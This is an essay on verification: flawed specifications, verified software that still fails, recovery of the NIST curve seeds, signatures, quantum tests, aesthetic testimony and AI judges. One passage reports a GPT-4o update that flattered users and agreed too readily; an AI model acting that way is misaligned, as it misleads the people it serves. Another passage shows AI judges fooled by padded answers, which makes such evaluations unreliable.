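De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised this problem in their 1979 attack on program verification. People start with an informal idea of what they want, but a proof needs a formal statement of it, and the step from one to the other can't be formal. De Millo and colleagues gave the example of the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. If the specification leaves out a rate, a program that also leaves it out will still pass verification.

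They also pointed out that a proof is worth less if the program and the specification are not independent. When a program fails during development, programmers often change the specification to match it, or the other way round. The two may then agree because they contain the same mistake.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and they use "verification" more narrowly than this report does. Verifying a product means showing that it meets its specification, while validating it means showing that it does what people need. A product can meet its specification and still fail to do what people need, as happened when a Lufthansa Airbus landed in Warsaw in 1993. The software was designed to keep the thrust reversers and wing spoilers from operating in the air, and it released the spoilers only when both main landing gears carried weight or the wheels were spinning fast. The pilots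 expected a crosswind and touched down on one side first, on a runway so wet that the wheels skidded. The other side came down about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software had done what its specification required, so a proof of the software would have passed. Only knowledge of how aircraft land on wet runways could have revealed the mistake.

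Models of natural systems are harder to validate, because nobody designed the system to match the model. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can prove such a model true, because some inputs always remain unknown and different models can fit the same data. They accepted that agreement with observations supports a model, but said it doesn't prove the model true.

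When groundwater is in a steady state, the water level in wells depends on the ratio of how much rain soaks in to how easily water moves through the ground. If both are twice as large as a modeller believes, the wells stand at the level the modeller expects, but a pollutant reaches the river in half the expected time. A formal proof that the program solves its equations correctly would hold whether the modeller's values are right or half the true ones. To tell these cases apart, someone has to make another measurement, such as timing how long dye takes to travel through the ground.

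### Where verified software still fails

The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, continue to test it. According to Paulson, they test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, speed, and whether the kernel's functions do what the developers intended. He also mentions a study of compilers that found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified compiler.

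In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified parts to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

A more recent example is zlib, a widely used library for compressing files. Lean (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI translated it into Lean and proved it correct. The central theorem states that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it gives back the original. But the theorem does not require the compressed version to be smaller, so a pair of programs that simply copied their input would satisfy it. The AI's version also had to pass zlib's ordinary tests, which such a pair would fail.

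In April 2026 a programmer attacked the Lean code with a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed files. The application code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, as quoted by jmason.ie (2026). But kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes two bugs the tool found outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, unverified C++ code that Lean programs rely on. A 156-byte file gave the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records, which exceeded the largest number it could store, so the total wrapped round to 23. The runtime then set aside 23 bytes and tried to read in far more. The other bug was in the part that opens archives, which used the stated size without checking it because nobody had specified what it should do with a false one.

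The wording of a theorem also limits what it covers. Suppose a proof shows that no input up to a fixed size can crash a single-threaded program with a memory error. That rules out a common and dangerous kind of failure. The proof does not cover larger inputs or a multithreaded version of the program, and it does not show that the program computes the right answer.

### Why an experimental finding has no standard form in Lean

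Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, so the Lean community could compare Alpöge's theorem with a standard statement. Scientific findings have no such standard statement. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a treatment has no significant effect. To write this claim in Lean, somebody has to choose the units, the probability distribution, the significance threshold and a description of how the researchers picked their patients. Different choices produce different theorems. Lean can check the proof of each one, but it can't show which theorem describes the experiment.

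One of their own test problems illustrates this. A box holds 50 balls, and someone draws ten without putting them back. All ten are black. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 75%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. How likely is the next ball to be black?

Suppose that out of every ten boxes, eight contain 35 black balls, one contains 47 and one contains 48, which fits the stated average and spread. If the first ten balls drawn from a box are black, the box is probably one of the two that are nearly all black, and the next ball has about a 90% chance of being black. Suppose instead that one box in twelve contains 21 black balls and the rest contain 39. The average is the same and so, after rounding, is the spread. After ten black draws, the box almost certainly started with 39 black balls, so 29 of the remaining 40 are black and the chance is 72.5%. Lean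 would accept a proof of either answer from the assumptions used to reach it.

Medvedev and his co-authors therefore divide the work. An AI agent proposes assumptions and writes a proof, Lean checks the proof, and a scientist approves or rejects the assumptions and the conclusion. They tried this on four small problems, including the box of balls and the cooling of a cup of coffee, with two AI models working separately. Both models reached acceptable answers to all four. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and the scientist had to read between 16 and 97 lines of each. One model's estimate of the number of fish in a lake took 43 runs of Lean and six rounds of human review.

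With this method, the scientist doesn't have to check the deductions, but still has to find out whether the assumptions are true. Medvedev and colleagues took the lake's survey results from a simulation, so a program had already fixed the correct model. For a real lake, somebody would have to count fish, and for the box of balls, somebody would have to open more boxes.

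## Facts about the world that a computation can confirm

A calculation alone can sometimes settle what happened decades ago. In October 2026, for example, anyone with a laptop could confirm how the US National Security Agency (NSA) had produced certain numbers in 1997, although the agency had never explained them. Cases like this seem to break the rule that an empirical claim needs an observation.

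### The unexplained seeds

Many websites prove their identity to browsers with ECDSA, a digital signature method based on elliptic curves. Each of the main curves has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. The US standards agency NIST adopted a set of curves in 2000 and published a *seed* for each, a 160-bit number that determines b through a scrambling function. The NSA had supplied the seeds, and Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the NSA gave no justification for them. Some people feared that the NSA had tried seed after seed until one produced a curve it could break.

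Only Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician who died in 2023, gave an account of how the seeds were made. He remembered hashing a joke such as "Jerry deserves a raise", but he no longer had the exact words, and none of his later guesses reproduced the seeds. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the missing phrases in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

Anthropic announced on 16 October 2026 that Claude had found a different origin in under half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes the search. Claude guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator, and compared 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds. In several seeds the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which is typical of lrand48, a generator supplied with the C programming language. Random seeds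 would show this pattern about once in 5,810 cases. With 34 combinations to try, a coincidence this unlikely could occur in about one search in 170, so the pattern was weak evidence by itself. Claude then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting number, which was a clock reading.

### Why a rerun is evidence

Anyone can now run the generator forwards. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the procedure is:

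1. Start the generator with the number 871,696,354. Many computers count time in seconds from the beginning of 1970, and this number stands for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
2. Collect the output one byte at a time and treat every 20 bytes as a candidate seed.
3. Compare the 1,842nd candidate with the published seed. All 160 bits match.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) gives the output of his own version of the program, in which six clock readings produce ten published seeds.

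Suppose a search covers 2ˢ starting points. Each has a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of matching a given seed by accident, so the chance that any of them does is about 2ˢ⁻¹⁶⁰. Every second of 1997 and 1998, combined with the first 7,026 candidates (as far as Valsorda's list goes), gives an *s* of about 39. Even with no limit on the date or the length of the run, *s* can't exceed 48 for this generator, because it has only 48 bits of internal state, which determine all its later output. The chance of an accidental match is then at most 2⁻¹¹², or about 1 in 5 × 10³³. Trying 34 generators of this size would make an accidental match 34 times as likely, but the chance would still be negligible.

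The match is convincing because Anthropic had no control over the seeds. NIST had published them 26 years earlier, so verifiers already had an observation that would be almost impossible if the seeds had come from a joke. The two-worlds argument therefore fails at its second step, which assumes that the verifier's observations are equally likely in both worlds. Claude added no new facts about 1997 but showed people what to compare. If Anthropic had supplied both the seeds and the clock readings, the match would have proved nothing, since anyone can run a generator and publish its output.

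The rerun shows which number started the generator, but not that the number came from a clock, because somebody could have typed it in. However, six numbers picked at random from the roughly four billion the generator accepts would all correspond to times in 1997 or 1998 only about once in 100 billion attempts, so a clock is by far the simplest explanation.

The rerun also doesn't show that the NSA accepted the first result it got, but it does limit how much choosing the agency could have done. Valsorda calculates that someone free to pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 usable candidates, would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. A search of that size would probably find a weak curve only if at least one curve in a billion or so had the weakness. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a technique for rigging the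 seeds, but it relied on 70 bits of freedom.

The NSA skipped about half of the valid candidates, and nobody knows why. *P-256 und die NSA*, from news.at, states that the agency published the first valid candidate each time, but Valsorda's list shows a valid one at position 876 of the P-256 run, long before the published one at position 1,842.

### Signatures and commitments

Sometimes the verifier has no trace of an event beforehand, but the prover's message would be very hard to produce if the claim about the event were false. This contradicts the third step of the two-worlds argument, in which a liar can send whatever an honest prover would send.

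A *digital signature* is evidence that somebody signed with a particular private key. The key's owner publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If a verifier picks a fresh random number and receives a valid signature on it, someone with access to the private key must have signed the number after it was chosen. This conclusion assumes that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from public information, that the owner has kept it secret, and that the public key belongs to its supposed owner.

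The first assumption is mathematical and unproven, and it can fail. The Hacker News (2026) reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, helped devise an attack that recovers private keys for HAWK-256, a small version of a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The attack takes about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server and does not affect any production system. Careless programming can also compromise a key's secrecy. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* describes a signing library that took its secret numbers from a generator with predictable output. An attacker who reconstructed the generator's state, much as Claude did with lrand48, could predict those numbers. The verifier still has to establish whose key it is, an ordinary question of fact, in some other way.

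A valid signature also doesn't make the signed statement true. If a farmer had digitally signed a letter about cowpox, Louis XV could have confirmed who wrote it but not whether cowpox prevented smallpox.

A *hash commitment* shows that someone had fixed a text by a certain time. It uses the same kind of cryptographic fingerprint that commits a prover to the record of a computation, and it assumes that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. If researchers publish the fingerprint of their analysis plan on Monday and the plan itself on Friday, they can't have rewritten the plan on Wednesday after seeing the data. The verifier must have seen the fingerprint on Monday or have a timestamp that the researchers could not forge. To show that a text is no older than a certain date, the writer can include something unpredictable, such as that day's lottery numbers.

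A commitment does not show how many others the same person made. A tipster could commit to all 1,024 ways that ten tennis matches might end, then reveal only the correct forecast. Recording commitments in a public register under real names would expose this trick. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a register in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, and separate organisations include fingerprints from each other's entries. To change an old entry secretly, someone would have to rewrite the other organisations' records too. Kavuri and colleagues suggest using such registers for scientific hypotheses, which would stop researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results, but not from inventing the results.

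### Effort and elapsed time

A *proof of work* is evidence that somebody has done a certain amount of computing. For example, the verifier chooses a fresh text, and the prover looks for a number that, when added to the text, gives a fingerprint starting with 40 zero bits. As far as anyone knows, the only method is to try one number after another, which takes about 1.1 trillion attempts on average, while checking the answer takes one. About one prover in ten succeeds, by luck, with a tenth of the average effort or less. A verifier who wants a more reliable measure can set many easier puzzles instead of one hard one. Bitcoin uses such puzzles so that rewriting its record of payments would take a lot of computing.

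The verifier can convert the number of attempts into time only if it knows the prover's hardware. A laptop that makes ten million attempts a second would take about 30 hours to solve this puzzle, and a specialised machine that makes 200 trillion a second would take about five milliseconds.

A *verifiable delay function* is designed to show that time has passed. The prover takes a starting number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number. Every squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The prover sends the final result with a short proof that the verifier can check quickly. If no chip can do a squaring in less than ten nanoseconds, 360 billion squarings take at least an hour.

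A lottery could accept entries from 11:30 to noon and pick the winner by running them all through an hour of repeated squaring. Someone who waited to see the other entries could not choose a late entry to steer the draw, because entries would close before they could work out its effect.

Anyone who knows the factors of N can take a shortcut. If N were 8,051, a prover who knew that it is 83 × 97 could find the result of a billion squarings with a few dozen multiplications. Real systems need a number with hundreds of digits whose factors nobody knows, or another calculation with no such secret shortcut. They also rely on the empirical assumption that nobody owns a chip much faster than the known ones.

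A correct answer does not show that someone put in effort or used a particular machine if there are easier ways to get it. In April 2026 the company Project Eleven awarded one bitcoin to Giancarlo Lelli for recovering a 15-bit elliptic-curve key with an IBM quantum computer. A 15-bit key has at most 32,768 possible values. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* reports that another researcher, Yuval Adam, replaced the quantum computer in Lelli's program with ordinary random numbers and recovered the key in a similar number of attempts, so the correct key did not show that the quantum computer had helped to find it.

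### Bell tests

To show that a device is quantum, a verifier needs a task that ordinary devices can't do. A *Bell test* is such a task for two devices that cannot communicate. In the simplest version, a referee sends each device a random bit as a question, and each replies with a bit. The devices win if their answers match, unless both questions are 1, in which case the answers must differ.

Ordinary devices can share a plan made beforehand, but no plan wins for all four pairs of questions. To do so, the first device's answer to 0 would have to match both of the second device's answers, which would therefore be the same. But the first device's answer to 1 would have to match one of them and differ from the other. A plan can therefore win for at most three of the four pairs, which limits ordinary devices to winning 75% of rounds on average. Devices that share entangled particles, whose measurement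 results are linked in a way that no plan can reproduce, can win about 85%. Over 1,000 rounds, ordinary devices win at most 750 on average, and quantum devices can win 854. If the referee requires 800 wins, ordinary devices pass about once in 10,000 tests, and ideal quantum devices almost never fail.

Winning more than 75% of the time also shows that the answers were not all settled in advance, so they can be used to generate random numbers. Nobody could show this from the numbers alone, because a liar might have memorised a list that passes every statistical test. The P-256 seed, for example, looked random for 26 years. Bierhorst and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals*, extracted 1,024 random bits from a Bell test with photons.

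Kavuri and colleagues turned the method into a public service in Boulder, Colorado. Two stations about 110 metres apart each measure one photon of an entangled pair. Each station records its result before light could carry the other's measurement setting to it. A minute of measurement provides 15 million rounds, and in the first 40 days 7,434 of 7,454 attempts each produced 512 certified bits.

The referee has to know some facts about the devices' surroundings, but not how the devices work. Kavuri and colleagues list the minimum assumptions: nothing travels faster than light, the questions are chosen independently of the devices, the measurements of time and distance are accurate, and the recorders are faithful and secure. If the stations were closer together than the referee thought, one device could receive the other's question before answering, and the devices could win every round. The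 third step of the two-worlds argument fails here only because somebody has measured the distance and checked the clocks.

### Testing a quantum computer over the internet

A client with only an internet connection can't check how far apart two stations are. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) therefore used a time limit instead of distance. They sent unpredictable circuits, which are lists of quantum operations, to a 56-qubit computer made by Quantinuum and asked for one 56-bit output from each. Every circuit makes some outputs more likely than others. A quantum computer tends to produce the likely ones by running the circuit, whereas Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate it. The client allowed 2.2 seconds per circuit on average, and the quantum computer took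 2.154.

The team then used supercomputers to score 1,522 of the 30,010 outputs. Unrelated guesses score about 0 on average, and a perfect quantum computer scores about 1. The device scored 0.32, just above the required 0.3, and fell short of 1 mostly because of errors in its operations. Unlike checking a certificate, the scoring took longer than the original work. It would have taken about 42 hours on Frontier alone, while the quantum computer spent 18 hours on all the outputs.

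The team certified 71,313 bits of randomness out of about 1.7 million bits returned. The figure is so low because a dishonest server might have simulated many of the circuits and passed off predictable outputs as quantum ones. The figure assumes that such a server has at most four times Frontier's computing power and uses only known simulation methods. Those methods could improve, so they are a less firm limit than the speed of light. The client's own contact with the device consists of timing its replies. Without that timing the test would be worthless, since a server with unlimited time could simulate every circuit.

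Other tests replace the time limit with a mathematical problem that even quantum computers are thought unable to solve. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) describes one that can show that a remote device is quantum. The device commits to a message, and the client then picks one of two challenges at random. A quantum device can answer either, but an ordinary one passes at most half the time. If an ordinary program could answer both, its owner could copy it after the commitment and give each copy a different challenge, and the two answers together would solve the hard problem. The owner of a quantum device couldn't do this, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and answering one challenge destroys what the device would need for the other. As with the two coloured balls, an ordinary device has about one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds.

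Mahadev's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018) uses the same idea to check a quantum computer's answers, including those for which nobody knows a short certificate. The prover commits to a quantum state. The verifier then has two possible challenges, one that tests the commitment and one that tests the result of the computation. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019) puts a dishonest prover's chance of passing one run at no more than 3/4, so it would pass 50 runs in a row less than once in a million attempts. The protocol assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve the *learning with errors* problem, which amounts to solving a large set of equations containing small random errors.

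The claim that the device is quantum is about the world, unlike the computational claim that the result is correct. But the client does not learn which device answered, because the company being tested could pass every question to a rival's quantum computer and forward the replies.

### Why most facts leave no such trace

A computation can confirm a claim about the world if the verifier already has data containing a sufficiently distinctive trace of the fact, or if the prover would have been very unlikely to be able to produce the message it sent had the claim been false. Most empirical claims meet neither condition.

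The seeds were an unusually good trace because lrand48 always produces the same output from the same starting number. One starting number reproduces all 160 bits, and hardly any other history would. Patients respond less predictably. A hospital's records may contain evidence about a drug, but many explanations will fit them, as with the milkmaids, and there are no records to examine if nobody has taken the drug yet.

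A message from the manufacturer doesn't help either, because the maker of a useless drug could send the same one. If the manufacturer used monitors that sign every reading with a built-in key, a valid signature would show that the reading came from one of those monitors, provided nobody had extracted the key. It would not show whose arm was in the cuff or which pills that person had taken.

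## Judgements of taste

No instrument measures beauty the way a monitor measures blood pressure. Wentworth's other example of a claim unlike a computation was that a car is ugly. To check this, somebody has to look at the car and respond to it. His essay had already used taste as an example of something money can't buy, with an argument from the programmer and investor Paul Graham.

### The design paradox

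Graham (2004), in *Great Hackers*, argues that managers without good taste can't make beautiful products by hiring a great designer, because they can't tell who the great designers are. Judging a portfolio takes taste, and he thinks design awards depend more on fashion and schmoozing than on ability. He calls this problem the *design paradox* and blames it for the ugliness of American cars.

Other explanations fit the cars as well. A car has to be safe in a crash, aerodynamic and roomy enough for passengers and their luggage, so a designer with excellent taste might still produce an ugly one. A company may also employ good designers and ignore them. A commenter on *Just hiring people is sometimes still actually possible* thinks this is Samsung's problem, because its designers lack the power to decide how the final product looks. But managers who can't tell which designers are good don't know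 whom to give that power, so Graham's problem also arises within the company.

Graham has similar trouble judging programmers. When he first met Trevor Blackwell, whom he now considers a great programmer, he thought Blackwell was a complete idiot. He concludes that the only way to judge programmers is to work with them, which a manager who can't program can't easily do.

How serious the design paradox is depends on what "this car is ugly" means. It could be:

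- a prediction about popularity, that most people in some group will dislike how the car looks
- a prediction about one buyer, that this particular person will dislike it
- a claim about merit, that dislike is the right response to the car, whether or not anyone has it

A prediction that people will like something can be right even when the claim that it is good is wrong. *My Delicate Taste*, a philosophy paper, opens with the example of Cordelia, a violinist in a Rebecca West novel who has some success on the concert stage although she has no real musical talent.

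### Asking enough people

A manager with no taste can check a prediction about popularity. The manager shows two designs to a random sample of likely customers and asks each to choose one. As with the coins, the manager needs more people to detect a split closer to even. If 55% of all customers prefer design A, the manager needs about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With 783, the manager declares a winner if at least 420 choose the same design. An even split would give each design about 392 votes on average, while a 55–45 split would give design A about 431.

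If each answer costs a dollar and takes a minute, the 55–45 test costs $783 and takes respondents 13 hours in total. The manager could also use such tests to choose a designer. Ten candidates each submit a drawing, and a knockout contest of nine comparisons picks a winner for about $7,000 plus the designers' fees. Chance will sometimes eliminate a slightly better drawing. But if "beautiful" means "popular", the manager can buy a beautiful design this way without having to judge any drawings.

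The result applies only to the kind of people who took part and to what they saw. Students may react differently from people who buy new cars, and people may react differently to a drawing than to a real car in a wet car park. The manager also has to choose the participants, because a designer could fill the sample with friends.

Even a well-run test reveals little about any one customer. Someone who predicts that each customer will prefer design A will be wrong 45% of the time, however large the sample was.

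### Trying it out

The most direct way for buyers to find out whether they will like something is to try it. This takes a few seconds for a picture, but nearly seven hours for a novel of 100,000 words at 250 words a minute, and a buyer may have to live in a house through a winter and a summer to know how they feel about it. The answer then comes too late to be much use, since someone who has finished a novel no longer needs to decide whether to read it, and moving out of a house is expensive. Reading only the first chapter is quicker, but a bad ending can spoil a novel that began well.

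A friend with similar taste can save the buyer this trouble. Suppose the friend has judged 20 films, and the buyer watched them all and agreed 17 times. If the friend's verdicts had nothing to do with the buyer's taste and matched it half the time by luck, they would agree on at least 17 films only about once in 776 cases. The friend did not control the buyer's responses to those films, so the record is evidence about the next film, though it is weaker evidence if a film studio has started paying the friend.

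A prediction about one buyer must also specify a date, because tastes change. Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, recalls that he was happy with fast food and TV dinners until he travelled with a friend who introduced him to more subtle cooking. Back in his small town, he found that burgers and fish sticks had lost their appeal. Nguyen thinks his aesthetic life had improved, although he now enjoyed less of the food around him. If he is right, good taste involves more than liking things, and claims about merit are more than predictions about who will like what.

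### Whether a response is merited

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant argued that anyone who calls a flower beautiful lays claim to everyone's agreement, as if beauty were a property of the flower, but that nothing can force anyone to agree. The reports of many observers can be adequate proof of an ordinary fact, but a hundred people's praise can't make a reader find a poem beautiful, and neither can a demonstration that it follows the critics' rules. Kant compared the reader to someone who hears that a dish contains only ingredients they like and still has to taste it. He therefore ruled out both ways of checking a claim, observing other people and calculating from principles, which left only the judge's own response.

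One of Kant's examples is a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful. Neither the public nor his friends can persuade him otherwise, and Kant holds that deferring to their verdict would be a failure of autonomy. Later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, the poet changes his mind of his own accord.

The example can also support the opposite conclusion. If the poet's later opinion is the better one, his friends were right about the poem before he was, and a publisher would have done well to believe them. Kant accepts that other people's disapproval can rightly make us doubt our own verdict, though he says it can never convince us that we are wrong. It is hard to see how their disapproval could be a good reason for doubt without being some evidence about the poem.

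Richard Wollheim gave the requirement its best-known form in 1980. His *acquaintance principle* holds that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that, except within very narrow limits, one person can't pass them on to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), Wollheim saw the principle as a consensus view that hardly needed defending.

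Later defenders appeal to how people talk. Someone who has never visited Portugal can say that Lisbon is its capital, but it sounds wrong to say that Picasso's *Guernica* is harrowing without having seen it. Critics reply that the remark may sound wrong only because it suggests that the speaker has seen the painting. The principle also needs exceptions. People can judge many paintings from a good photograph, and they readily accept that some lost works were beautiful although nobody alive has seen them.

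*Pessimists* about aesthetic testimony think it illegitimate to form aesthetic beliefs on someone else's word alone, and *optimists* disagree. In *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, Hopkins (2011) advises pessimists not to deny that testimony can provide aesthetic knowledge. If an informant has been right often enough, we must sometimes be able to gain knowledge by inferring that their next verdict is right too. He suggests that a separate norm makes it wrong to use this knowledge. Historians follow a similar norm when they trust a colleague's judgement but won't adopt it until they have worked through the evidence themselves.

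Hopkins says that the norm doesn't apply when someone is choosing a film, because they can't watch all of them first. It does apply after the film, so a viewer who can't decide whether it was good should not rely on a friend's praise to decide. Optimists can answer that there is nothing wrong with doing so. They can also ask why anyone should obey such a norm, a question that Hopkins leaves open.

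Aaron Meskin, an optimist, agrees that most people's word about art is worth little, but he gives ordinary reasons. Snobs praise works they don't enjoy, and many people lack the education to judge. He points out that relying on others seems less objectionable when the subject is natural beauty or a mathematical proof. One difficulty is that nobody has a good way to measure how unreliable judges of art are. Hopkins adds that if widespread disagreement about art gives viewers a reason to distrust other people, it also gives them a reason to distrust themselves.

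Jon Robson goes further and puts aesthetic testimony on a par with other testimony. In *A social epistemology of aesthetics*, Robson (2014) uses research on echo chambers to argue that people's judgements of art already depend heavily on what others think. His later book, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Aesthetic Testimony*, also argues that if an aesthetic judgement is a belief, the usual rules for beliefs should apply, and these allow people to learn from others. A pessimist can reply that people may borrow their opinions without being entitled to. Many people also feel uneasy about borrowing a verdict even when they know the critic is reliable.

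Nguyen explains this unease without denying that a borrowed verdict can be correct. He takes whatever pills his doctor prescribes, but adopting a jazz expert's opinion of a Thelonious Monk solo in the same way would seem wrong to him. In medicine the right answer is what matters, but he argues that the value of art lies mainly in looking, interpreting and making up one's own mind. Aiming at the right verdict is like trying to win a board game, where players have to try but can enjoy the evening even if they lose. Deferring to an expert skips that activity, like looking up the answer to a puzzle.

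Nguyen gives the example of Brandon, who follows the audio tour in every museum. Brandon looks at each painting and accepts a verdict only when he can see for himself what the guide describes. This satisfies Wollheim's principle, and Nguyen would trust many of Brandon's opinions. But Brandon never chooses what to look at or reaches a view unaided, so he misses most of the point of going to a museum.

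Optimists reply that a critic's verdict may prompt people to look harder. Nguyen accepts this and objects only to verdicts that end the inquiry. His later essay *Art as a Shelter from Science* compares appreciating art to a game with rules that people have made for themselves. One critic agrees with him that the purpose is appreciation, but sees no need for the comparison with games.

Nguyen's argument allows a car company to rely on an expert, because its managers want a beautiful car and can do without the pleasure of working out which design is best. Hopkins's norm presumably wouldn't apply to them either, since they have to choose a design and can't judge the candidates. Only the stricter view that nobody can learn about beauty from another person would rule out delegation. The managers would still have to find an expert with good taste, which is the problem Graham described.

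### Testing an expert's taste

A manager can't solve this problem by choosing a critic who shares their opinions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, agreement is evidence of similar taste but not of good taste. A manager with bad taste would choose a critic with equally bad taste.

David Hume told a story in 1757 that suggests a better test. Two men tasted wine from the same barrel. One found it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other apart from a slight taste of iron, and the bystanders laughed at both. But when the barrel was emptied, an old key on a leather strap lay at the bottom. The bystanders could now tell that both men had tasted something real, although they couldn't taste the leather or iron themselves. As with the two coloured balls, the test shows that a judge can detect a difference, but not which of two wines is better.

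A buyer can also test whether judges agree with themselves. At the California State Fair wine competition, Robert Hodgson had judges taste three samples from the same bottle without telling them. He reported in 2008 that only about one judge in ten kept all three scores within the same medal range. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. Judges this inconsistent are poor guides to merit, but consistent scores wouldn't show that a judge has good taste.

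Hume thought the best evidence of a work's merit was lasting admiration across different countries and ages, like that given to Homer's poems for two thousand years. Over that time, fashion and the author's personal influence fade. This test is too slow for a car company, which needs an answer before the model goes out of production.

### When the judge is the measuring instrument

Judgements of taste can also seem easy to verify. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, counts whether an image looks good, whether a joke is funny and whether a sudoku solution is valid as easy to verify, and whether code meets its specification as hard to verify. He distinguishes *internal* properties, for which human judgement is the ground truth, from *external* properties, which depend on the world beyond that judgement, and regards the internal ones as easy to verify.

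He is right about jokes. The seller has to supply the joke itself, so the buyer can test it directly and can't be misled about whether it made them laugh. A drug manufacturer can supply only a report about patients, and a false report can look exactly like a true one. The claim "you will find this funny" is still empirical, because the buyer doesn't know the answer before hearing the joke, but checking it takes very little effort.

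This works when the claim is about the buyer's own immediate response, but not for everything that people settle by judgement. Cunningham himself lists the quality of an academic paper as hard to verify. Someone who enjoys a violin recital knows that they enjoyed it, but not whether a trained musician would have. Cordelia's audiences could likewise be right that they enjoyed her performances and still misjudge her talent.

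People's immediate response may also differ from the one that matters. In the early 1980s, Coca-Cola ran taste tests with about 190,000 people, and some 55% preferred a new, sweeter formula to the old one. With so many people, chance was not a plausible explanation. But the tests measured how people responded to a small serving, not how they would feel about losing a drink they had known for years. The company replaced the old formula in April 1985 and, after many complaints, brought it back within three months.

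Judges can also respond to flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that praised users and agreed with them too readily. Users had liked it in trials before the release, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The trials had correctly measured whether people liked the answers, but the company also needed to know whether the answers were good for them.

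Cunningham models a related problem in which a reader sees only the sum of a text's quality and its polish. Suppose careful authors score 6 for quality and 4 for polish, while careless ones score 3 and 1. Their totals, 10 and 4, are easy to tell apart. If AI then raises everyone's polish to 5, the totals become 11 and 8, and the gap shrinks from 6 to 3. Readers will then rely more on the author's reputation, unless AI also makes it easier to check quality directly.

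### How well AI judges match people

Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that AI models have verified, including readability. An AI judge of taste substitutes for human judges, so someone first has to compare its verdicts with theirs.

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about which of two chatbot answers was better 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Yuval Kirstain and colleagues trained a model that same year to predict which of two AI-generated images a user had preferred. It was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 68% for people who made the same predictions. Daniel Fein and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tested, agreed with readers' votes on 73% of pairs of short stories. Models that they trained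 on such votes reached 78%.

Even a perfect judge would score below 100% on tests like these. If people split 55–45 on every pair, a judge that always picked the more popular item would agree with a randomly chosen person only 55% of the time. A score of 70% may therefore be close to the best possible for pictures people disagree about, but poor for pictures nearly everyone agrees about.

In a 2024 study, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked experienced creative writers to assess 48 stories for creativity. None of the language models the researchers tested gave assessments that correlated positively with the writers'. Newer models may well do better, but finding out requires another comparison with experts.

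People who know that an AI will judge their work can also tailor it to that judge. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. A seller with access to the same judge can try tricks in private until one works, so a buyer who relies on an AI judge still needs to show some of the winning entries to people.

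## Delegating inquiry when the answer cannot be checked cheaply

A car company can learn for under $800 which of two drawings its customers prefer. Many other findings cost as much to check as they did to obtain. Suppose a property firm needs 200 sites surveyed for polluted soil. Its own staff could do each survey for $5,000, a contractor charges $4,000, and the only way to check a survey is to repeat it. If the firm's staff repeat every survey, each site costs $9,000, which is more than if they had done the work themselves. If they repeat one in five, the firm breaks even, so it saves money by hiring the contractor only if it leaves more than 80% of the reports unchecked.

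### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished *search goods* from *experience goods*. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before they pay, but they can judge experience goods, such as wine, only by using them. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality a buyer may never learn.

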